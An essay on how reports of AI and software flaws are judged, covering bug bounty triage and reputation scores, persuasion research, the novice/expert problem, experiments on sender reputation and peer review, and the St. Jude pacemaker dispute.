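# How reports of AI flaws and warnings about AI are judged: source, presentation, tone and evidence

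## What happens to a report, and why recipients rely on cues

A flaw in an AI system is any behaviour that can cause harm. Some flaws are also vulnerabilities, which somebody can use to break a security property of the system, for instance to read another user's data. Outsiders who find a flaw usually cannot fix it, so they can only report it to the developer or maintainer. The report achieves something only if the person who opens it believes it and acts. A general warning, such as a public claim that a certain kind of AI system is dangerous, also depends on being believed, but unlike the recipient of a report, its audience cannot test it on demand.

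Few recipients have time to investigate every message. Often they look first at who sent it and how it reads, and perhaps at what the sender might gain, to decide how much work it deserves. A credibility heuristic is a quick rule of this kind for deciding whether to believe a claim from cues about its source or form, without checking its content. How well such a rule serves the recipient depends on the cue and on what else the recipient could have done with the time.

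### One report from submission to publication

Suppose a company sells an AI assistant that answers questions about files its customers upload. Ana, a nurse who tests software in the evenings, notices that an oddly worded request makes the assistant quote two sentences from a file she never uploaded. If the sentences come from another customer's file, she has found a vulnerability.

Before writing, Ana reads the company's disclosure policy, its published rules on what outsiders may report, how, and with what protection. Some vendors have no reporting channel. The policy includes a scope, which lists the products and kinds of flaw the company accepts reports about, and a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith. The company also runs a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for valid reports. *Merchants of vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2026)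 describes such programmes as paying only the first valid reporter, and only for reporting privately, so Ana has reason to hurry.

In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel ask for a report to include the system concerned, timestamps, a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the policies it violates. For flaws in a model's outputs, they also want to know how often the bad output appears, because a model may answer the same request differently each time. Ana writes that her request produced the bad output in 9 of 40 attempts.

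She submits through HackerOne, a platform that hosts bounty programmes for many organisations. Triage, the first sorting of reports into those to investigate and those to close, can begin before any person reads her text. HackerOne's *How Hai Triage Works* describes a paid service in which an automated system checks a new report, typically within 5 to 15 minutes. The system may forward the report to the analysts who validate findings or queue it for a human to sort. When it has enough information and confidence, it may also request more details or close the report. If the reporter comments on an automatic closure, a person reviews it. According to Tony Lee, who runs the platform's triage operation, automated agents were processing close to half of all reports by November 2026, mostly the clear-cut ones (Lee, 2026, *Navigating the AI Wave*).

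An analyst reads Ana's report and asks for more evidence, because her screenshot can't show whether the two sentences came from a stranger's file or the assistant made them up. So she sends a proof of concept, a demonstration that lets the recipient see the flaw directly. She opens two new accounts, uploads a file containing an invented phrase from one, and gives the analyst a request that retrieves the phrase when made from the other. Some recipients insist on a proof of concept. In *Raising the bar*, the code-hosting company GitHub tells reporters that a report is incomplete if it only argues that something could lead to harm.

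The analyst repeats the steps and sees the phrase on the sixth try. This confirms the behaviour, but the company still has to decide whether it wants reports about it. *HackerOne Process*, a handbook page from GitLab, another code host, describes how staff review the platform's validation and then determine whether the report is out of scope, describes an intended feature, is merely informative or duplicates an earlier one. Valid reports within scope get a severity score on a standard scale from 0 to 10. Ana's leak is in scope. If she had reported that the assistant gives dangerous advice on drug doses, the company might well have refused the report, because it would have described a flaw but not a vulnerability. Longpre and Appel observe that developers who include AI systems in their bounties often accept only security flaws.

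The report's status is now Triaged, which on HackerOne means that somebody has validated it and passed it on for repair, but the flaw has not yet been fixed. Engineers change the assistant, Ana confirms that the request no longer works, and the company marks the report Resolved. Publication comes last. Bounty programmes typically rely on coordinated disclosure, under which the reporter stays silent while the vendor prepares a repair. This keeps the method from attackers, but it also leaves users unaware of a danger while they are exposed to it, which Gal-Or and colleagues consider a drawback.

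### Closing labels and the reporter's score

Most reports to Google's bug bounty programmes never give a product team a bug to fix, according to *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025), which used the company's own data.

Every closed report on HackerOne gets a label, and most labels change the reporter's reputation score, which starts at 100 and cannot fall below 0. The values below come from HackerOne's *Report States* and *Reputation*.

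| Label | Meaning | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | The organisation has fixed the vulnerability | +7 |
| Informative | The information is valid but requires no action | 0 |
| Duplicate | Somebody reported the issue earlier, or the organisation already knew of it | +2, 0 or -5, depending on the earlier report and the timing |
| Not Applicable | The report contains no valid, reproducible issue and demonstrates no security consequence | -5 |
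| Spam | The report describes no legitimate vulnerability, or is incomprehensible, abusive or promotional | -10 |

A reporter gains the seven points when a report reaches Triaged and loses them if it later closes under a label other than Resolved. A bounty adds between 10 and 50 more, depending on how the payment compares with the programme's average. Without bounties, a newcomer with one Not Applicable and one Spam would need three Resolved reports to get back above 100. High scorers become eligible for private programmes, and the platform limits how many reports low scorers can submit.

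These labels are poor guides to what the recipient believed. Informative covers out-of-scope reports, issues the organisation has already listed as known, and risks it has decided to accept. HackerOne also applies it automatically when a reporter leaves a request for more information unanswered for over 30 days. *From Reviewers' Lens* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a report that consisted of a few words and a picture showing that a website revealed the full path of a file. The issue was real, but the reviewer closed it as Informative because the site was outside the programme's scope. At GitHub the same kind of refusal can lose the reporter points, because staff close reports in categories the company lists as ineligible as Not Applicable, a label used elsewhere for claims nobody could reproduce. HackerOne's rival Intigriti avoids some of this confusion, because its *Submission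 lifecycle* gives "out of scope" as a separate reason for closing a report.

### Disbelief, scope and repair

A report may fail because the recipient does not believe it, because the recipient believes it but rules it out of scope, or because the organisation accepts it but does not fix the flaw. Only the first is plainly a credibility judgement. A clearer text or a better-known reporter might overcome disbelief, but neither would widen the scope or free an engineer to fix the flaw. The backlog of accepted but unfixed reports is also sizeable. According to HackerOne, submissions rose by 76% while unresolved critical vulnerabilities rose 25-fold.

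In practice the cases blur. A reviewer who half doubts a report may find it more comfortable to call it out of scope than to call it false, and an outsider who sees only the label will not know. The comment thread is more useful, since it may show whether anybody tried the steps and what they saw. If somebody did try and nothing happened, the refusal is still disbelief, but a test produced it and no heuristic was needed. (With an AI system the test can fail on a true report. At Ana's rate of 9 in 40, an analyst who tried only three times would see nothing almost half the time.)

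### When people fall back on cues

Two social psychology theories of persuasion, both from around 1980, predict when people will judge a message by its cues. One, the heuristic-systematic model, began with Chaiken's *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (1980). In systematic processing, people assess whether the arguments support the conclusion. In heuristic processing, they apply a simple rule, such as "experts can usually be believed", to something easier to see. Careful reading is more reliable but takes more effort, so Chaiken expected people to read carefully when they care about being right and to use rules when saving effort matters more to them.

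In her first experiment, she gave students an interview with a university administrator who either praised or insulted undergraduates and offered either two or six arguments for a proposal. Some students expected to discuss that proposal later, and others expected to discuss a different one. Those who expected to discuss it changed their opinions more when they got six arguments, and the administrator's likability made no reliable difference. The other students changed their opinions more when the administrator was likable, and the number of arguments made no reliable difference. The direct comparison between the two groups was statistically weak, but a second experiment, with 80 students in Toronto, showed the contrast clearly. When the proposal would take effect only years later, one argument from a likable speaker moved these students' opinions by 4.7 points on a 15-point scale, while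 five arguments from an unlikable speaker moved them by 2.2.

Petty and Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model similarly distinguishes a central route to persuasion, in which people think about the arguments, from a peripheral route, in which they rely on cues. In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) objected that Chaiken's students could have counted arguments without weighing them, which would make the number of arguments another cue. They therefore kept the number at eight and varied the quality. Their 145 students heard a case for a compulsory final exam, to start either next year or in ten years, and believed that it came either from a high-school class or from a national commission under a Princeton professor. When the exam was ten years away, the source's expertise made a significant difference. When it was a year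 away, expertise did not, and the quality of the arguments mattered more.

These experiments varied the stakes. Both models treat time and expertise as matters of ability. People who lack the time or knowledge to follow an argument have to rely on cues, however much they care. Students rating campus proposals are very different from analysts with a queue of reports. *Persuasive Communication of Risk Information* (Verplanken, 1991) came somewhat closer, with a field test on adults who received information about the risks of burning coal for electricity. More credible sources were more persuasive only among people whose levels of involvement and enjoyment of thinking made close reading unlikely.

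According to the models, triage analysts are more likely to read carefully because they have a professional stake in being right and know more than most readers, but time pressure makes them more likely to rely on cues. Report volume at HackerOne in the third quarter of 2026 was 130% above the year before, according to Lee, and if most reports lead nowhere, the expected benefit of reading any one closely is low. Cues therefore probably matter most in the first minutes and in unclear cases. *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing* (1994) provides experimental support for the prediction about unclear cases. Readers with little at stake followed the source's credibility alone. Readers with much at stake considered the content, but when the message was ambiguous, the source's credibility affected how they interpreted it.

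Using cues can be rational. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) reject the division into two routes because they see both facts about the source and arguments in the text as evidence from which a reader draws a conclusion. But cues often provide weak evidence. Chaiken warned that people who rely too heavily on simple rules may more often reject messages they should have accepted and accept messages they should have rejected. For a recipient of reports, the first error is a missed report, a true one that somebody closed or ignored, and the second is a false report that somebody accepted. The number of each error that a rule produces depends partly on the base rate, the share of incoming reports that turn out to be true.

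The two errors also hurt different people. A false report wastes hours of the recipient's time, a complaint Zheng and colleagues record from several people, including the founder of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool. Rejecting a true report mostly harms users, and the recipient may never find out. Recipients will therefore learn more from experience about the false reports they accepted than about the true ones they rejected.

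### How a non-expert can choose whom to believe

Psychologists ask when people rely on cues. The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked when they are justified in doing so. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and cannot become an expert before having to decide. He lists five kinds of evidence that the novice might use:

1. the arguments that each expert gives, including how well each answers the other
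2. agreement from other experts
3. appraisals of the experts by third parties, among them formal credentials
4. the experts' interests and biases
5. their track records

He is wary of several of these. An expert who rebuts every point while the rival rebuts none has given the novice some reason for trust, but a coached speaker can look just as quick and smooth without the knowledge. Agreement is worth less than a head count suggests, and Goldman shows why with probabilities. Let H be the disputed claim. If expert X believes H, the novice should revise their odds on H by the ratio of two likelihoods, P(X believes H | H is true) / P(X believes H | H is false). When a second expert, Y, agrees, the novice should multiply by a further ratio:

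P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

If Y is as likely to follow X when X is wrong as when X is right, this ratio is 1, and Y's agreement adds no evidence. Ten people reposting Ana's screenshot doesn't change the odds, but one person repeating her test with two accounts of their own can change them a good deal.

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Novices can't judge an expert's past claims when they are made, but some of those claims become checkable later. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse for a day in 2130, but on that day anybody can see whether it happens. Flaw reports can become checkable within days, and a bounty platform's score is in effect a tally of such outcomes, though an imperfect one where a reporter loses as many points for a true but ineligible report as for a baseless one.

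Unlike Goldman's novice, who cannot test the disputed claim, an analyst triaging a report with a proof of concept often can, and lacks only the time. But triage shares a difficulty that Levy (2024) raises in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*. He accepts that people use Goldman's criteria and that the criteria are useful, but he thinks they only extend trust from sources a person already trusts to new ones, and cannot show someone who trusts the wrong sources where to begin. To tell whether a consensus is independent enough to count, for example, one already needs to know a lot about the field. Similarly, a company that takes a reporter's score as evidence is trusting whoever closed the earlier reports. Ana, who has sent only one report, starts with the same 100 points as every other new account.

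## Judging a report by the reporter's reputation

An analyst opening a new report usually can't tell whether it is true, but can often see the sender's reputation score. If past success predicts future success, the score helps the analyst decide which reports to spend the most time on. But an analyst who gives familiar names the benefit of the doubt will close some true reports from people like Ana, and each closure can lower the score the next analyst sees.

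Evidence on how much a reporter's reputation affects the way a report is judged seems to conflict. Bounty records and peer-review experiments suggest a large effect, while trials with security warnings found little or none.

### Reputation and outcomes on HackerOne

Zheng and colleagues examined whether similar reports fared differently depending on who sent them. They collected 9,942 publicly disclosed HackerOne reports, of which programmes had accepted 8,542 and refused 1,400. Software converted each text into numbers representing its meaning, and the researchers compared reports about the same type of weakness. Two reports matched if their similarity was at least 0.8, where identical texts score 1. The researchers kept the matches that had ended differently and ranked the outcomes by their effect on the reporter's reputation score, from Resolved through Informative and Not Applicable down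 to Spam.

This left 259 pairs. The reporter with the higher reputation got the better outcome in 155 of them (59.85%), and the reporter with the lower reputation did in 66 (25.48%). In the other 38, the reputations were equal. Excluding these ties, the higher-reputation reporter got the better outcome 70% of the time. This is unlikely to be due to chance, even though one report can appear in several pairs.

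Zheng and colleagues treat this as preliminary evidence that a reporter's standing influences reviewers. But the pattern could arise even if no reviewer ever looked at a score. The researchers took the scores from public profiles, apparently after the outcomes had already changed them. Suppose two newcomers with 100 points each send similar reports, and the programmes mark one Resolved and the other Not Applicable. Their profiles now show 107 and 95, so reviewers seem to have favoured the reporter with the higher score, although the two scores were equal when the reviewers decided. One outcome hardly changes an established reporter's score, but reporters earn high scores by finding real flaws, so their next report is also more likely to be sound.

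The researchers also counted a missing score as zero, which is 100 points below a newcomer's score. If reporters with missing scores did worse than others for a reason unrelated to reputation, their pairs would still count as evidence for a reputation effect.

Reports with matching texts may describe problems of different seriousness. One of the pairs concerns clickjacking, in which an attacker loads another site's page in an invisible frame and tricks visitors into clicking on it. A reporter with 8,342 points told Palo Alto Software that one of its applications allowed this, and the company fixed it. A reporter with 44 points sent almost the same demonstration to Kubernetes, an open-source project, about its website. Kubernetes closed the report as Informative because a hidden click there could not change anything sensitive, and the reviewer gave no sign of doubting the reporter.

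Disclosed reports are also an unusual sample. Programmes had accepted 86% of them, a far higher share than Google accepted. The rejected reports that someone chose to disclose may also differ from most rejected reports.

### Borderline reports and the base rate

A second analysis by Zheng and colleagues looks like stronger evidence because it concentrates on doubtful cases. They trained a language model to predict reviewers' decisions from the text of a report, then split the reporters at the median reputation. Among the reports that the model classified as invalid, reviewers accepted 59% of those from the high-reputation group and 31% of those from the low-reputation group. The researchers concluded that reviewers are more lenient towards people they trust.

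This would follow if the model reliably distinguished valid reports from invalid ones, but it identified fewer than half of the reports that reviewers had rejected. The comparison also has an arithmetical problem. Readers can reconstruct the underlying counts from the published rates, and these counts add up to the 1,989 reports the researchers had set aside for testing.

| | High reputation | Low reputation |
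|---|---|---|
| All reports | 995 | 994 |
| Reviewers accepted | 923 (93%) | 786 (79%) |
| Reviewers refused | 72 (7%) | 208 (21%) |
| Model judged invalid | 54 | 141 |
| Reviewers accepted, among those the model judged invalid | 32 (59%) | 44 (31%) |

The high-reputation group contained few refused reports, so a larger share of the model's "invalid" verdicts in that group were on accepted reports. Similarly, in medical screening, a larger share of positive results are false alarms where a disease is rare, even if the test is equally accurate everywhere.

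The difference in overall acceptance, 93% in the high-reputation group against 79% in the low-reputation group, can explain the gap without any special leniency in borderline cases. In the low-reputation group, the model wrongly rejected 5.6% of the accepted reports and correctly rejected 46.6% of the refused ones. At those rates, it would have rejected about 52 accepted and 34 refused reports in the high-reputation group. Reviewers would then have accepted about 60% of the reports it rejected, almost the same as the 59% that Zheng and colleagues found. The difference in overall acceptance could reflect better reports, more trusting reviewers or both.

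In the same counts, high-reputation reporters sent 54% of the accepted reports and 26% of the refused ones. By Goldman's method, dividing the first share by the second gives a rough likelihood ratio of 2.1, so a high score roughly doubles the odds that reviewers will accept a report. In a queue where one report in five is valid, a high score would raise the probability that a report is valid from 20% to 34%, and a low score would reduce it to 13%. These figures probably overstate how useful reputation is as a cue, since the scores include the outcomes they are supposed to predict.

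A difference of that size is useful for deciding what to read first, but it is a poor reason to refuse a report. A recipient who ignored the low-reputation group would have missed 786 of the 1,709 accepted reports, or 46%.

### How a score can feed on itself

Suppose, though, that Zheng and colleagues are right and that reviewers do favour familiar reporters in doubtful cases. The score would then partly measure its own past influence. The size of this effect depends on the platform's points. If a reporter gains 7 points for an accepted report and loses 5 for a refused one, and p is the probability of acceptance, the average change per report is:

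7p − 5(1 − p) = 12p − 5

Reporters in the high-reputation group, with a 59% acceptance rate, gain about 2.1 points on average from a borderline report, while those in the low-reputation group, with a 31% rate, lose about 1.3. After ten such reports, a reporter in the first group has gained about 21 points and one in the second has lost about 13, even if their reports were equally good. Reporters break even at an acceptance rate of about 42%.

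This calculation assumes that programmes label every refusal Not Applicable. If they labelled every refusal Informative, which deducts no points, the averages would be +4.1 and +2.2, and both reporters' scores would rise. Whether a newcomer with a mixed record slowly gains reputation or loses it therefore depends on which label programmes use for refusals. GitHub closes ineligible reports as Not Applicable, so the harsher outcome is more likely there. Bounties would widen the gap, and the limit on low scorers' submissions gives them fewer chances to recover.

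But most decisions are not borderline. The model judged only 5% of the high-reputation reports and 14% of the low-reputation ones invalid. Across all the reports in the table, with 5 points deducted for every refusal, high-reputation reporters average +6.1 points and low-reputation reporters +4.5. Both groups would gain less or lose points in an ordinary queue with many more refusals.

Whether this is a harmful loop also depends on why high scorers' reports are accepted more often. The score is working as intended if their reports are simply better, but if trust causes even part of the difference, their advantage accumulates. *The present and future of peer review*, a review of research on academic refereeing, makes the general point that small biases can add up to large disparities when many decisions build on one another.

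### Who gets their bugs fixed

Bug trackers, the lists where software projects record faults, provide older evidence from outside the bounty system. *Characterizing and Predicting Which Bugs Get Fixed* (Guo et al., 2010) examined bugs in Windows Vista and Windows 7. According to *Bug-fix Time Prediction Models* (Bhattacharya and Neamtiu, 2011), the study found that Microsoft was more likely to fix bugs reported by people with higher reputations, and fixed them faster. Bugs were also more likely to be fixed when the person who opened them worked on the same team or nearby.

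This fits the idea that people are more likely to believe reporters with good reputations, but colleagues have other advantages. Someone who sits near the responsible engineer can explain the fault in person and follow up later. People with experience of the product also know which bugs are worth reporting.

Bhattacharya and Neamtiu looked for the same relationship in 512,474 reports from five open-source projects: Firefox, Thunderbird, Seamonkey, Eclipse and Chrome. They measured reputation as the number of bugs a person had both opened and fixed, divided by one more than the number they had opened. The extra one prevents beginners from getting a perfect score, so a person with one success in one attempt gets 0.5 and someone with ten in ten gets 0.91.

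The correlation between this measure of reputation and the percentage of the bugs a person reported that got fixed ranged from 0.02 in Eclipse to 0.15 in Chrome. Even in Chrome, reputation accounted for only about 2% of the variation. Bhattacharya and Neamtiu concluded that open-source projects give each bug equal attention, whoever reported it.

The data don't fully support that conclusion. The formula may largely measure how often contributors fix their own bugs, which has little to do with whether anyone else believed them. The plotted percentages of bugs fixed are also puzzlingly low, reaching only about 8% in Firefox and staying below 1% in Chrome and Eclipse, so they may instead show each person's share of all the project's bugs. In Eclipse, reputation had a non-negligible correlation of 0.48 with the time taken to fix a bug, but higher reputations unexpectedly went with longer waits.

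The two studies measured people with different roles, and neither could separate the effect of a reporter's name from the effect of the report's quality. Separating the two would require sending the same report under different names. The studies therefore do not show that companies judge by reputation while open-source projects judge by content.

### Sending the same warning under different names

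In *Understanding the Role of Sender Reputation in Abuse Reporting and Cleanup*, Cetin, Jhaveri and colleagues (2015) tested the effect of a sender's reputation using warnings about hacked websites. An anonymous contributor gave the researchers addresses of sites that criminals were using to spread malicious software through Asprox, a network of hijacked computers. They randomly sampled 486 addresses and assigned each one to a control group, which got no warning, or to one of three senders: an unknown individual with a Gmail address, Delft University of Technology, or StopBadware, an established non-profit that fights malicious software.

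The warnings went to the company hosting the site and to the site's owner. Each gave the site's address, the time of detection and a detailed description of what the malicious program did. The warnings differed only in the sender's email address and the location of a page with cleaning advice. The researchers then checked the sites for 16 days. They analysed two periods separately because the criminals changed their methods in between and the infections became harder to identify.

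| Sender | December 2014: number of sites | Cleaned | January–February 2015: number of sites | Cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 17 | 35% | 229 | 26% |
| Unknown individual | 23 | 70% | 57 | 49% |
| University | 17 | 65% | 61 | 44% |
| StopBadware | 20 | 81% | 62 | 48% |

A warning from any of the three senders clearly helped, but no difference between senders was statistically significant in either period. The December groups were too small for a firm conclusion, since StopBadware's lead of 11 points over the unknown individual had a margin of error of roughly 25 points either way. In the second period the two were almost level, with a margin of about 18 points. An advantage as large as the 28-point gap in the HackerOne data is therefore unlikely in this setting, but the experiment could have missed an advantage of 10 or 15 points.

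Many recipients may never have considered who sent the warning. The experiment mainly tested hosting companies, because 173 of the 240 warnings to site owners bounced. Of the 89 contacts that replied, 78 sent automatic messages, most with a ticket number. An employee who works through numbered tickets and can open the suspicious address has little need to ask who sent the email.

Cetin and colleagues tested whether the kind of organisation a sender belongs to makes a difference. None of their senders had a history of accurate warnings with the recipients, and they did not conclude that reputation is worthless. Many hosting companies keep lists of trusted reporters, and some act on those reporters' messages automatically. A bounty score is more like that earned trust than like a university's email address.

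A much larger trial in Germany did find a difference between senders. In *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, Maass, Stöver and colleagues (2020) wrote to the owners of more than 4,000 websites that used Google's visitor-tracking service without turning on a privacy setting that shortens visitors' internet addresses, which German authorities consider mandatory. The message came from a private citizen, a university computer science group or a university law group, and it arrived by letter or email. It described the problem as a matter of visitors' privacy, as a breach of European data protection law, or as a breach that could lead to a fine. Each combination of sender, delivery method and description had its own group, making 18 groups plus a control group.

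About a month later, before any reminders, the following shares of owners had fixed the problem:

| What varied | Version | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Law group | 45.0% |
| | Private citizen | 40.1% |
| | Computer science group | 38.6% |
| Medium | Letter | 44.4% |
| | Email | 33.7% |
| Framing | Breach of the law, with possible fine | 49.9% |
| | Breach of the law | 43.4% |
| | Privacy | 30.4% |
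| No message | Control group | 7.0% |

The choice of sender moved the result by at most 6.4 points, against 10.7 for the medium and 19.5 for the framing. Only the difference between the law group and the computer science group was statistically significant among the senders. The choices together mattered a great deal: 60.6% of owners responded to a letter from the law group mentioning a fine, but only 18.0% to an email from the computer scientists about privacy. (Final results were higher throughout, but the researchers accidentally mentioned fines in all the law group's reminder letters, so the early figures give a fairer comparison.)

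When Maass and colleagues surveyed the owners, respondents found the law group's messages the most trustworthy and the private citizen's the least. Yet owners acted on the citizen's messages about as often as on the computer scientists', so reputation in the ordinary sense does not explain why the lawyers did best. Maass and colleagues suggest that recipients considered whether the sender might plausibly cause trouble if ignored. A stranger who cites data protection law could be preparing a complaint, whereas a computer scientist probably isn't. The researchers collected no data on this, so it is a guess, but it would also explain why three earlier trials, including that of Cetin and colleagues, found only small differences between senders.

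The survey results also show why repair rates are an imperfect measure of belief. An owner may believe a warning and ignore it, or doubt it and comply to be safe. An analyst doing triage, by contrast, mainly decides whether a claim deserves more work, and the sender usually can't threaten anything if the analyst declines.

### Famous names in peer review

Academic referees' work is closer to triage. They have limited time to read a technical text by somebody who wants it accepted, and they must recommend what happens next. Researchers have also experimented more directly on referees.

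In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) randomly divided a web search conference's programme committee into two halves. Only one half could see the authors' names and institutions, and each paper went to two members from each half. Seeing the names multiplied the odds of a positive review by 1.63 for papers with a famous author, 1.58 for papers from a top university and 2.10 for papers from a top company. If a paper has a 20% chance of a positive review when the names are hidden, those multipliers raise it to about 29%, 28% and 34%.

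Some of this may come from how committee members chose papers. They bid for the ones they wanted to review, and those who could see authors' names bid for fewer papers and favoured top institutions. Famous authors may therefore have attracted reviewers who already liked their work, while reviewers who couldn't see the names chose by topic.

In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) removed that difficulty by sending a single manuscript to hundreds of referees. It was written by Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua, who worked at the same university. Smith had won a Nobel prize in economics and had about 54,000 citations, while Inoua was at the start of his career and had 42. A finance journal invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the paper. In the main comparison, the invitation named neither author, and the referees saw a manuscript with Smith's name, Inoua's name or no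 name only after they agreed to review it.

When the paper carried Inoua's name, 65% of 101 referees recommended rejection, compared with 48% of 110 when it carried no name and 23% of 102 when it carried Smith's. Only 10% of referees who saw Inoua's name recommended acceptance or minor changes, compared with 59% of those who saw Smith's. Referees who saw Smith's name also gave higher marks on every question about the paper, including whether the data supported its conclusions, even though the data were the same in each version. Huber and colleagues attribute this to a halo effect, in which a good impression of the author spreads to qualities that the referee is supposed to assess separately.

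The disadvantage for the unknown author was less robust than the advantage for the famous one. In another group, the invitation named Inoua, and the people who still agreed to read the paper judged it more mildly, with verdicts that did not differ significantly from those on the anonymous version. Bounty analysts, however, usually work through a queue rather than volunteering for reports because the sender is unknown.

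Older experiments in which researchers swapped names are weaker evidence. Tomkins and colleagues describe one by Peters and Ceci, who resubmitted twelve published papers to the journals that had printed them, under invented names and institutions. Editors and referees failed to recognise nine of the papers and rejected eight of those, often for supposedly serious flaws in method. But nobody resubmitted the papers under their original names for comparison, and referees disagree so often that some good papers fail a second review whoever wrote them. When a large machine-learning conference reviewed some submissions twice, the results implied that a second committee would have accepted only 38% to 64% of the papers the first accepted.

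Referees may still be right to consider names. Kruglanski and Thompson argue that a fact about the source can be evidence, and a Nobel laureate's papers may well be better on average. One manuscript can't show whether the referees gave the name too much weight. A better test is to compare how well judgements made with and without names predict later success. *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, a field experiment with 530 conference submissions, found that both kinds of rating predicted eventual publication about equally well, although visible names favoured submissions with more senior co-authors.

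Hiding the names did not make reviewing reliable either. Reviews with names shown and reviews with names hidden agreed on only 40% of the top-rated submissions, partly because ratings are noisy whether or not referees see the names. Research described in Information Matters' *does double blind peer review reduce bias* (2022) found that hiding names reduced the advantage of prestigious authors less than expected and increased disagreement among referees. Seeing names may therefore increase agreement among referees without making their judgments more accurate.

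### When a name changes the decision

The experiments may have produced different results because a name matters mainly when it gives recipients information they need and cannot easily get another way. A referee cannot quickly test whether a finance paper makes an important contribution, so the referee relies on the author's record. A website owner can check a privacy setting in minutes, and the researchers supplied a tool for this, so the sender's name adds little information about whether the problem exists. The name may still help the owner judge whether ignoring the message is risky, which would explain the law group's small advantage.

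This also agrees with the persuasion experiments in which the source's credibility affected how careful readers interpreted an ambiguous message. Huber's referees had reason to read carefully and still rated the same evidence differently. Careful reading is therefore not enough to remove the effect of reputation when the text leaves room for judgement.

No experiment has shown that reputation matters less as a claim becomes easier to check. The bounty data and the bug trackers are compatible with this account but lend it little support, because better reporters may simply have sent better reports. The trial by Cetin and colleagues counts against it. Infections were harder to verify in the second period, so the sender's reputation should have mattered more, yet the three groups' results differed less than before. However, with about 60 sites in each group and so many automated recipients,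 the trial might have missed a moderate effect.

Another possible explanation is that personal fame sways readers but institutional standing does not. The peer-review experiments used individuals famous in the readers' own field, while the website trials used institutions that recipients may barely have recognised. Tomkins and colleagues' results make this less plausible, because their referees also responded to top universities and companies, though the referees knew those institutions.

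Reports about AI systems probably fall between the two settings. Ana's leak is close to the website case, because the analyst can reproduce it with two accounts. A report that an assistant gives women worse career advice than men is closer to a manuscript. The analyst has to judge whether the sample was large enough, whether the comparison was fair and how much the difference matters. The reporter's good reputation could influence each of these judgments.

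### A trial with AI flaw reports

None of the experiments above used reports of AI flaws. A suitable trial would send analysts identical reports under randomly assigned names, and could limit deception by borrowing a method from the peer-review studies. An established researcher and a newcomer could write each report together, as Smith and Inoua did with their paper, and each copy would name one of them or neither. Where the platform displays reputation scores, the analyst would see the named author's real score.

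The reports should also differ in how easily an analyst can check them. Some would describe a flaw that appears every time, and others a flaw that appears in perhaps a fifth of attempts. If the account above is right, the reporter's name should matter more when the flaw is intermittent. The trial would also need some mistaken reports. Without them, analysts might accept more reports from famous names either because reputation helps them recognise true reports or because it makes them accept more reports, true or false.

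Tomkins and colleagues set themselves two ethical rules that would also apply here: a submission's chances should not depend on its experimental group, and the researchers should not lie to participants. The company could satisfy the first rule by sending every true report to its engineers, whatever the analysts decided. The second is harder to follow when some reports are mistaken. Analysts would have to agree in advance that their queue would include some test reports over the following months, a few of them wrong, and the researchers would explain the details afterwards.

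The trial would have to be larger than Cetin and colleagues' trial. It would need about 170 reports under each name to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 50% to 65%. Comparing the effect of names between easy and difficult claims would take several times as many reports, so multiple companies would probably have to take part.

Besides the final label, the researchers should record how many times each analyst tried the steps. An analyst who tries three times will miss a flaw as intermittent as Ana's almost half the time, while one who tries ten times will miss it only 8% of the time. If an unknown reporter gets three tries and a respected one gets ten, the unknown reporter's true report is far more likely to go unconfirmed, even though both analysts could honestly write that they had tested the claim.

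## Judging a report by what the reporter stands to gain

Interests and biases are fourth on Goldman's list of evidence for a novice, and they are often easier to discover than whether a claim is true. A reporter who profits from alarm has a reason to exaggerate. If the reporter would have announced a flaw whether or not it existed, Goldman's likelihood ratio is 1, and the announcement makes the flaw neither more nor less likely. A financial stake can make a reporter's word worthless as evidence, but a demonstration that the recipient can repeat doesn't depend on the reporter's word.

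What the reporter gets paid for also matters. Ana earns a bounty only if the company confirms the flaw she reports, so she has a reason to be right, although she may be tempted to overstate how serious it is. A short seller borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back more cheaply. It profits if investors believe bad news for long enough, whether or not the news is true. Two older disputes over hardware involved short selling, or suspicion of it, and in both the manufacturer eventually confirmed flaws.

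### St. Jude's heart devices

In August 2016 the investment firm Muddy Waters announced that it was betting against the shares of St. Jude Medical, which made pacemakers and implanted defibrillators, because attackers could hack the devices. The security company MedSec had found the flaws. In Hedge Fund Alpha's copy of *Muddy Waters Is Short St. Jude Medical, Inc. (STJ)*, Muddy Waters disclosed that MedSec had licensed its research to the investors and received pay linked to their profits. The two firms had skipped the usual private notice to the manufacturer, saying they doubted that St. Jude would put patients before profits. The report also cited a cardiologist, MedSec's medical adviser and a member of its board, who was telling his patients to unplug their home monitors.

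Those monitors, called Merlin@home, read data from a patient's implant by radio. Muddy Waters said an attacker could buy one on eBay for about $35 and use it to make an implant malfunction or drain its battery. The firm also saw a "strong possibility" that St. Jude would lose close to half its revenue for about two years while it recalled and repaired its devices.

St. Jude's shares fell sharply that week. Within days, researchers at the University of Michigan had tested part of the evidence. Muddy Waters had offered a screenshot of error messages as proof that an attack had crashed a defibrillator. As University of Michigan's *Holes found in report on St. Jude medical device security* (2016) explains, the researchers produced the same messages from a properly working defibrillator whose wires were not connected to a heart. Kevin Fu, who led the criticism, was careful to call the report inconclusive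 rather than false. (Fu had an interest of his own to declare, as co-founder of a start-up in medical device security, but the researchers had no financial ties to any of the three companies.)

St. Jude sued for defamation. In October, Lincoln Daily News' *Hired experts back claims St. Jude heart* quoted the company as wanting to hold accountable "those looking to profit by trying to frighten patients". Muddy Waters had hired a former CIA polygrapher to analyse St. Jude's written reply, and according to Hedge Fund Alpha's *St. Jude Medical, Inc. (STJ)*, he or she found signs of deception throughout. None of this helped patients know whether a stranger with a home monitor could trigger a shock.

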